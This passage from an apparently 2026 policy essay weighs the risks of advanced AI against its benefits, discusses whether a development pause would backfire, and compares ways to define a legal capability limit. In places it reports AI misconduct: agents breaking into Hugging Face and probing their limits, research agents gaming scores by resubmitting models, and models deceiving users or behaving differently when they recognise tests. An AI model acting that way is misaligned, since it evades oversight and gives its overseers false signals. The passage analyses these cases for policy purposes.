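Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Estimates for the United States are about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for yearly consumption, so v(c) is about 6. If growth is 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, which is higher than v(c), so it makes sense to begin. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

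How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and describe it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich a person already is. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, the benefit shrinks much faster, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

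The difference is so large because utility has a ceiling when γ is 2. By Jones's numbers, life at today's American standard has a value of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. A single gamble for infinite wealth would therefore be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven.

Jones says his figures for the yearly risk are "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones also points out that poor people would reasonably accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption does more for them.

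The acceptable risk rises if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Jones's institute at Stanford, quotes him as saying that halving death rates would raise the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that, unless people get unusually lasting satisfaction from wealth, growth justifies only a small risk of extinction and the case for accepting a large one rests on longer life.

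### What about people who are not yet born?

The calculations of lifespan so far count only people now alive, but Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

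Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can still use the formula for a year's delay, with m now standing for the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity in that year. If that chance is one in a thousand and p is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers p by more than 0.08 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even greater risk, which worried him.

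Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people must weigh speed against safety. In his new paper he works out what follows from that, so he has not simply changed his mind. In the online discussion, he wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but thought it might be part of a sensible position.

Some readers thought it too implausible to be worth considering. One was sure that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if people still lived happily and nobody died early. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave their debts to future citizens.

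Both observations are probably correct, and even a modest concern for later generations changes the result considerably. Another reader rebuilt Bostrom's simplest model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

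### The treatment may not work

All the large numbers depend on a treatment nobody has seen. A defender can reply that even a small chance of it is worth a lot. Suppose a successful superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and that otherwise they would live their usual 40. The average after success would be 176 years, and the gamble would still lengthen the average life if p is below 77 percent.

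This reply works only if 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, and his later calculations allow for some of this reluctance. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of death of up to 50 percent if the treatment were certain to work. If it had a one-in-ten chance of working, she should refuse any risk above 9 percent.

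Bostrom suspects that people who think a life is more or less complete at 70 are really thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still value their time, but it is of little help in judging whether people would value a thousand more years.

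The treatment might also reach only some people. If one person in ten received it, the average would again be 176 years and the limit 77 percent, but the other nine would have risked their lives without benefiting.

### Who has agreed to the operation?

A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want to take this risk. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the discussion that Bostrom's comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and in effect lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient can use a risk analysis to make up her own mind, and that the analysis is just as useful whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defense of doing the analysis, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result.

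A better reply is that people who would die during a delay have not agreed to it either. Readers of Bostrom's paper argued about whether blocking a cure harms the sick or only fails to help them. One remarked that patients don't sue a scientist who retired a year before she would have found a cure. Another replied by comparing a government that halts AI research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. A legal ban is closer to the gunman, because it uses force. But governments keep untested drugs off the market even though some patients die waiting for them, and most people accept this because the drugs might be harmful. A patient who takes an untested drug also risks mainly her own life, while those who launch a superintelligence would be risking the lives of people who had refused to take that risk.

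That difference cannot be reflected in Bostrom's arithmetic. In a footnote, he lets p stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of humanity that does. One reader concluded that, under the simplest model, it would also be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain to extend the lives of the other 3 percent by 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model omits much that matters, including how fairly the years are shared out, and that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that a gain in average life expectancy cannot by itself show that the gamble is permissible.

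Neither a launch nor a ban could get unanimous consent, so in practice the objection is a demand that some legitimate public process decide. Bostrom would find it hard to leave the decision to a simple majority, because he thinks there is a case for giving extra weight to people who are badly off, and by his reckoning they should want superintelligence sooner. But people may not want what he calculates is best for them. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström mentions that he is 58, so he has more to gain from an early launch than a 20-year-old does. Yet he describes acceleration in present circumstances as "abhorrent" and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

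## Could slowing down make the danger greater?

Even Bostrom's case for a short wait assumes that each year of delay makes the eventual launch safer. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a halt would make it more dangerous. She predicted that safety researchers would have only outdated models to study during the halt, that the work would move to less careful people, and that capability would jump when the halt ended. She also thought that enforcing a halt worldwide would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. No government imposed a pause, so nobody has tested these predictions directly, but later research and events bear on most of them.

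### What builds up during a halt?

Suppose a law forbids training any model with more compute than today's largest one, but lets companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. Researchers call these unused chips and methods an overhang. When the law expires, a company could use them all in one enormous training run, without first building the intermediate models in which it might have found faults. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this, because they leave people little time to notice a problem and correct it.

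The compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Better methods also let a company get the same result from less compute, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates this gain at about 3.5-fold a year. Together, the two multiply what researchers call effective compute by nearly 16 each year. The table applies these rates to a two-year halt on larger training runs. Its second row uses Belrose's figure that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years.

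| What companies do during the halt | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Possible jump at the end | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep expanding their data centers | 20-fold | 12-fold | 250-fold | 24 months |
| Only replace old chips with better ones at the same cost | 1.7-fold | 12-fold | 21-fold | 13 months |
| Obey a cap on total chip capacity | None | 12-fold | 12-fold | 11 months |
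| Obey the cap, and improve methods at half the usual rate | None | 3.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 5 months |

Capping chips as well as training more than halves the jump, because only the better methods remain to be used. It might also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers find them by running experiments on chips. In the model behind the 3.5-fold estimate, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of capability. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered under various caps, and concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow discovery dramatically. A cap that might do so would be a tenth to a hundredth of the compute that frontier models used in 2025. Belrose noted that most proposals for a pause didn't limit chips, because so many other industries need them.

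Even the 250-fold jump would only bring a company to where it would have been without the halt. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause therefore gains time if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during it. The company also probably wouldn't catch up quickly or completely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that developers learn from each training run, so a huge run goes better after several smaller ones.

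A government could also raise the limit gradually. In the table's first case, a ceiling on training compute that rose 4.5-fold a year after the halt would restore the ordinary pace. Later models would arrive about 13 months late rather than two years, because companies could have kept using better methods in the training runs that the law still allowed. Belrose doubted that governments would be so careful and expected them to lift a pause hurriedly once other countries began to catch up. A court might also strike down the limit suddenly. These risks are a good reason to decide what follows a halt before it begins, though a law can't guarantee that later governments will keep to the plan.

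There is little historical evidence that pausing a technology leads to a sudden jump in progress afterwards. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found that such jumps are uncommon. Land speed records were a partial match, but the fast progress did not last. A reader of the version at AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the rarity of past overhangs is not very reassuring.

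Extra chips could even make development safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) imagines a company that spends its first year on safety research while its compute quadruples. The development it had planned then takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and the company can use some of the rest for more safety research. In his scenario, a plan like this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent if safety research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and a company would have little reason to use its chips this way unless the law required it.

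Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. That assumption was easier to accept in 2023 than it is now, when leading researchers warn of an intelligence explosion. If a sudden jump in capability may come even without a pause, the risk that a pause would cause one is a weaker argument against pausing.

### Does safety research need more capable models?

Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, and Belrose argued that alignment researchers must also test their ideas on real models to see what goes wrong. The pause proposed in 2023 would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced mostly theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading.

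The break-in at Hugging Face supports her point, because GPT-4 could hardly have organized such an attack, and researchers who had only GPT-4 would not have seen one. But the incident counts against her expectation that training would remove secret harmful plans because they don't improve a model's score. In OpenAI's case, training reinforced the agents' habit of probing their limits.

Capable models can also do some of the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study, carried out largely at Anthropic, in which teams of five agents tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, one at a time. The agents all ran Claude Opus 4.8, and the faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training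 method and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They could see the scores and one another's results, but not the test questions, and the rules forbade them to make the small model imitate a stronger one.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on an unseen test and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly left the models' other abilities intact. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas about seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

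In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Developers will need existing models to help align more capable successors, and this experiment is closer to that task.

Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. The study did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

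Four researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute doubt that such results extend to the hardest safety questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that no test can score the most important judgments, such as whether good behavior in an experiment means that a model is safe in the world. Researchers also have to judge how strong several pieces of evidence are when combined. Suppose each of five tests has a one-in-ten chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will pass it only once in 100,000 times, but if the errors all come from the same blind spot, all five will pass it once in ten. AI agents trained to satisfy human reviewers would tend to make mistakes that reviewers miss, and copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

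AI agents that help with safety research may speed up capability research more, because capability research usually has a measurable score to improve. Chen and colleagues share this worry. They expect some serious faults to appear only in work that lasts for days, which would make each safety experiment much slower. More capable models could therefore help safety research while it still falls further behind capability research.

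Belrose's point is also a weaker argument against a halt today than it was in 2023. A ban on larger training runs would not take away Opus 4.8, and the Anthropic study required training only small models. Researchers could probably make progress for some time with what they already have. Eventually, though, they would need to study faults that only more capable systems show.

### What if only the careful stop?

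Belrose expected any real pause to cover only some Western countries. The least cautious researchers would join laboratories in other countries, working remotely if necessary, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would spend more on AI to try to take the lead while they had the chance.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates this effect with a second model. In it, a follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from advances that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, that help shrinks to nothing as the follower closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A leader that halted alone for less than a year would therefore keep some of its lead. But if the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Gan took some of these figures from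 a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose others for illustration.

He also finds that a rule can make the leading country safer but the world less safe. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower a chance to catch up at a high level of capability. In the model, the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. Reserving fixed shares of compute for customers and safety research instead spreads the delay over the whole period.

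If both countries pause but keep adding chips, the pause becomes riskier over time. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed two years later. The leader would then have less time to discover the breach and respond, which is another reason to cap chip stocks.

The objection assumes that those who carry on are less careful than those who stop. That is plausible but not certain, since OpenAI, which supports pacing, ran its July tests without its usual monitoring. The objection also doesn't apply to a halt that rivals observe too.

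### How much policing would a limit require?

Bostrom described the most extreme form of enforcement in 2019, in setting out his vulnerable world hypothesis. He proposed that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing states. If anyone could destroy a city with ordinary materials, for example, the police would have to stop practically every attempt beforehand. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag around the neck that constantly transmits video and sound. Software would watch for suspicious behavior and alert officers, who could send a police unit or a drone. He put the cost at around $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. If the danger came from states, an authority above them would need the power to make them comply.

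Bostrom warned that despots could use this surveillance system to prevent rebellion, and that a world government under a bad ideology might never allow people to try anything else. He did not recommend building the system, and left open whether its protection would be worth those dangers.

Training frontier AI currently requires large data centers, so enforcing limits on it would not require watching people at home. Under a plan from the AI Futures Project that Gan describes, the United States and China would declare their compute, inspectors would count the chips, and training would take place only in audited data centers.

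That advantage might not last. If methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 2,100-fold in five years. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost less than $500,000. A long ban would have to cover ever smaller computers or restrict research into better methods, which would bring back Joy's problem of inspecting ordinary laboratories.

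Requiring licenses to train advanced AI models can concentrate power. A company that already has a frontier model could go on selling it while the law kept a new competitor from training a better one. Regulators would probably rely on the established companies for expertise, which would give those companies influence over the rules. A government that controlled every large data center might also exempt its own projects. Outside inspectors, public rules and limits that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce these dangers, though a determined government could get around all of these safeguards.

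But power could also become concentrated if AI is not limited. Belrose fears sudden jumps partly because one or a few AIs would gain immense power, and a company that automated its research first might get so far ahead that no one could compete with it. Her warning about tyranny is a good argument for keeping enforcement narrow and hard to abuse. To show that a limit would be worse than none, she would also have to show that power would stay more widely shared without one.

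### Do safeguards only postpone the disaster?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safeguards might increase the danger by preventing minor failures, which would let companies continue until a much more powerful system fails. They compare this to a rock climber who is bound to fall and asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend should refuse, because a better grip would only let her climb higher before she slips.

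The argument depends mainly on the assumption that a serious failure is bound to happen. Suppose a failure without safeguards would certainly kill 10,000 people, while any failure with them would come later and kill a million. The safeguards do great harm if the later failure is also certain, but they save lives on average if they prevent it in more than 99 percent of cases. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can become so reliable, because safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and causing damage takes much less precision than preventing it.

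An early failure also has to change what developers do next if it is to prevent a worse one. If they recover and carry on as before, allowing the early failure may have achieved nothing. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the July break-in and then kept developing more capable models.

The claim that safeguards are certain to fail is most plausible if AI capability keeps rising indefinitely. With a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, disaster is about 10 percent likely within ten years and over 99 percent likely within 500. A limit on capability would stop the rise and might keep the yearly chance from growing. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. If their argument succeeds, it counts against relying on safeguards while capability rises indefinitely, and in favor of setting a limit.

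## Where could the line be drawn, and how would it be measured?

Anyone who wants to limit capability has to tell developers which systems are forbidden, in terms an inspector can check. The main proposals describe the forbidden systems in words, cap training compute, forbid a combination of properties, or limit how well a model may predict text.

Three existing systems show how much these lines differ. GPT-6.2 is one of OpenAI's newest frontier models. AlphaFold is far better than any person at its one task, predicting protein structures. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took much less compute to train than today's frontier models. It still does well on hard problems because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Few people still worry about DeepSeek-R1 itself, but it is a useful test because a later model might reach a dangerous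 level by the same route.

### A definition in words

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, so developers would need to know exactly what the word covers. The sponsors changed their definition that month. A first press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' early summary of the plan, set a lower bar, covering any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

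On a plain reading, that wording would probably have banned products already available, including GPT-6.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek's, had "reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks". That is almost the same test, and models have improved a great deal since then.

By 23 September the definition had become an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An AI that only matches people no longer counts, and "most domains" is stricter than the earlier "a broad range". But the bill's sponsors still seem to treat human performance as a single level. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* criticises people who test AI for doing this, because performance at one task varies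 wildly with a person's intelligence, knowledge and experience.

Whether the definition covers GPT-6.2 may depend on whether the model is compared with a typical adult or with the best person in each field. A typical adult can't write a working program, translate Finnish or prove a theorem, so the model may well exceed her across most domains that involve written work. It does not exceed the best person in every field, and models' judgment is still weak in places. The definition might therefore ban a product that people use every day under the first comparison, and no existing system under the second. The result also depends on who decides what counts as a domain. A company could count law, medicine and programming as only three domains and split the things its model does badly into thirty, so that the model falls short in most of them.

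Legislators could reduce the vagueness by naming the people AI is to be compared with, such as the median licensed professional in each of 50 listed occupations. A regulator would then need 50 good tests and would have to replace them often. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that models had mostly outgrown GPT-3-era tests by the time of GPT-4.

Both versions of the definition also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. This would include a narrow but sufficiently dangerous system that a comparison with people across most domains would miss. However, nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government.

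The sponsors would also ban systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these "superintelligence precursor characteristics" the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Regulators can test for these more easily than for superintelligence itself, but present models already deceive their users at times, so a strict reading of the deception clause would ban nearly every chatbot. A broad reading of the weapons clause might even cover AlphaFold, since knowing a protein's shape can help people design toxins as well as medicines. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, so its sponsors presumably expect regulators to read these clauses more narrowly.

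A definition in words has the great advantage of covering a dangerous system however the developer made it. If a longer chain of reasoning made a successor to DeepSeek-R1 superhuman, the successor would be illegal even though its training was cheap. But because the tests come after training, a company could break a ban on development before it knew it had. A system that was legal at launch could also become illegal years later if someone found a better way to use it.

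A developer who wanted to stay below the line would have a reason to test its models badly. Companies usually choose tests that show their models at their best, but under a ban they would want low scores, and could get them by giving a model too little time or training it to fail. Scores might also be too low without any intent to cheat, since models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and Pachocki expects them to get better at recognizing tests.

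### A cap on training compute

Arithmetic operations are much easier to count than abilities. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text. A network with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion pieces, needs about 10²⁵ operations, which would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips roughly a month. Developers know this figure before training begins, so they can't cross the line unknowingly.

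The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would pause AI systems trained with at least a set amount of compute until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the threshold is 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, and the department's secretary would adjust it every year. Counting both kinds of arithmetic keeps a developer from avoiding the pause by switching number formats. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any that they had not yet released. Unless the rules made an exception, a company also could not retrain a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

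Other proposals draw the line elsewhere. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill, sets it at 10²⁶ operations, according to the legislative site Congress Docket. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

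Training GPT-6.2 almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations, and training AlphaFold took far fewer. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a company could train a new model with that much compute under the House bill but not under the treaty. However, a limit based only on compute would treat general and narrow systems alike, and a future biology program might need more than 10²⁵ operations even if it could only do biology. Scher and colleagues would therefore make explicit exceptions for safe, specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

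A fixed cap also gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The pace may now be faster because AI does part of the research, so the table also shows a sixfold yearly reduction. Each entry is the compute a developer would need today to match what 10²⁵ operations would produce later.

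| Years after the cap begins | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁸ |

After three years at the slower rate, a developer who obeyed the House bill's original cap could build a system that would have required more than S. 2938's 10²⁶ operations at the start. To hold capability steady, the secretary would have to lower the cap over those three years to about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, or to about 4.6 × 10²² at the faster rate. She would also have to estimate the rate, largely from methods that companies keep secret.

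The treaty has the same problem. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, then in a little over four years, training runs below 10²² operations, which need no approval, could match what runs of 10²⁴ produced at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence and have inspectors check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods.

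A cap on training also doesn't count the computation a model does when people use it. A model does about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If a model with 100 billion weights wrote ten million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one five-millionth of what its training took. Longer reasoning can add a lot of ability for very little compute. Aguirre's proposed cap on running AI could limit how fast a system works or how many copies run at once. But it would be hard to set the cap low enough to prevent one long chain of reasoning without also shutting down ordinary services, which write far more text every hour.

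Developers could take advantage of this gap. A company might train a model just below the cap and then spend its money on having the model reason for longer. It might also train a smaller model on examples written by a large model it already owns, which would give the smaller model some of the large one's ability without repeating the large one's training. A regulator could also count the compute that went into the examples, but it would have to trace where every model's training data came from.

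### A forbidden combination

Aguirre would draw the line at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He avoids some of the bill's vagueness by comparing machines with the most capable people, so a full AGI, in his sense, matches or exceeds top human ability in all three properties. He would also make developers who combine the three liable for any harm their systems do, even without proof of negligence, and would shield developers of more limited systems from that liability. This would give companies a financial reason to stay well away from the line.

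This proposal handles AlphaFold better than the others because it allows a narrow program however far it surpasses people. But a program that broke into computers by itself, better than any human hacker, would also fall outside the limit because it isn't general. The proposal would leave such systems to separate rules that become stricter as the risk increases.

GPT-6.2 is a harder case because its autonomy depends on how people set it up. It has very little in a chat window, where a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. A developer can turn the same model into an agent, perhaps in an afternoon, and it can then work unsupervised for hours or days, as the July agents did. A company could therefore sell a general and highly intelligent model as a tool, and any customer could make it autonomous. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and do this without dealing with the company that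 made it.

A rule about combinations would therefore have to apply to the people who use models as well as those who train them, or require developers to build in restrictions that users can't remove. Aguirre favors something like the second approach, since he wants engineers to make tools controllable in proportion to their capability. Nobody yet knows how to make such restrictions hold reliably once a model's weights are public.

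A company could also easily follow the rule in name only, by having an employee approve an agent's plan once a day without reading it and calling the result a supervised tool. Regulators could require approval of each important step, but they would have to decide which steps are important, and waiting for approvals would use up much of the time that agents save. This problem has grown since early 2025, when Aguirre could write that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. Developers have since put enormous effort into agents, and changing one setting is now enough to give most frontier models all three properties, at least for moderately long tasks.

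Some legislators have adopted part of the idea. According to Congress Docket's summary, the definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The Sanders–Casar definition does not mention autonomy, so it could also cover a machine that only answers questions.

### A limit on prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit based on the score by which the company mainly judges its pretraining. The score is called cross-entropy. For each piece of a test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Then average the negative logarithms over all N pieces:

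cross-entropy = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

If a model gives a probability of 50 percent to one piece of text and 25 percent to the next, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the cross-entropy, is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, here about 2.8, so Pachocki also calls cross-entropy log-perplexity. Lower scores are better on both measures. Developers calculate the score on text they kept out of the training data, because a model could do well on its training text by memorizing it.

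The figures Pachocki released come from OpenAI's internal code. The third column below converts each score into the average (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct next piece, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Average probability of the correct piece | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
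| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further large changes, of unknown kind |

The improvements look small because most pieces of code, such as brackets, are easy to predict. Once a model predicts those well, its average can improve only through the rare pieces that take some understanding of what the program does.

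Pachocki thinks pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and later training mainly draws them out. Nobody knew beforehand that mathematical discoveries would begin at about 0.76, so he wants a limit that does not require guessing which ability will come next. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and stay within it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought.

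He sees this as urgent because AI may soon transform pretraining research as suddenly as it transformed mathematics at OpenAI, where solutions to long-standing problems began arriving one after another. He thinks this could happen as early as 2027, and that monitoring and alignment would probably not improve fast enough to keep up. A limit on perplexity would still apply if AI did all the research or if better methods reduced the compute needed, and the second is a clear advantage over a compute cap. Tenobrus, a commentator at METR, made this point in remarks collected by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though he was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural measure to set limits around.

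Pachocki admits four weaknesses, and most of his critics' objections develop one of them. He concedes that different companies' scores are hard to compare, as did Microsoft's AI chief, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies use different test texts and cut text into pieces differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 45 percent, for a cross-entropy of 0.80. Another splits the word in two and gives the halves probabilities of 50 and 90 percent. The whole word's probability is still 45 percent, but the cross-entropy, averaged over two pieces, is only 0.40. Averaging over characters instead of pieces would largely correct this. Agreeing on a test text is harder, because OpenAI won't give its private code to rivals, and a public text would soon end up in training data.

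Even OpenAI's series may have this problem. GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the change. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so its pieces tend to be longer and harder to predict. Without a correction, later models would look less improved than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the curve could explain its whole shape, a long flat stretch followed by steep improvement in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

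Perplexity also doesn't measure any task that people care about. Google DeepMind researchers have said that a low score does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. A model can be excellent at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki would agree, and treats this as a reason to stop before reaching scores where the abilities are unknown. But without such predictions, nobody can show that a score of 0.70 is safer than one of 0.65, or safe at all.

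The most serious weakness is that the score doesn't reflect anything developers do after pretraining. Pachocki himself says that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, most of OpenAI's progress over those years could still have happened. Such a limit would also do little to restrict DeepSeek-R1, since its long reasoning would hardly affect its score. AlphaFold has no score because it doesn't predict text.

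Finally, nobody knows how low the score can go. Some text is impossible to predict, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a name, so even a perfect model would score above zero. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only 13 percent if it is 0.3. So a regulator would not know whether a small step past the limit was a minor or a huge advance. Pachocki expects small steps to matter more as models approach the lowest possible score.

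A developer could also make its model look worse than it is. For example, the tested version could give the most likely next piece of text a probability of 60 percent instead of its usual 80, without losing any knowledge. An inspector could detect and reverse this trick with access to the weights, but not by relying on the company's own figures. Inspectors would find it harder to detect a company that left the kind of code used in the test out of pretraining and taught the model that code afterwards.

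Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date. Reuters noted that he also did not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Mowshowitz still wants every frontier company to publish its scores. Even if the scores aren't comparable between companies at first, a steep improvement in one company's scores would show outsiders that its pretraining was speeding up.

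### How the lines compare

The table applies each line to the three systems. For perplexity it assumes a first limit of 0.70, though nobody has formally proposed one.

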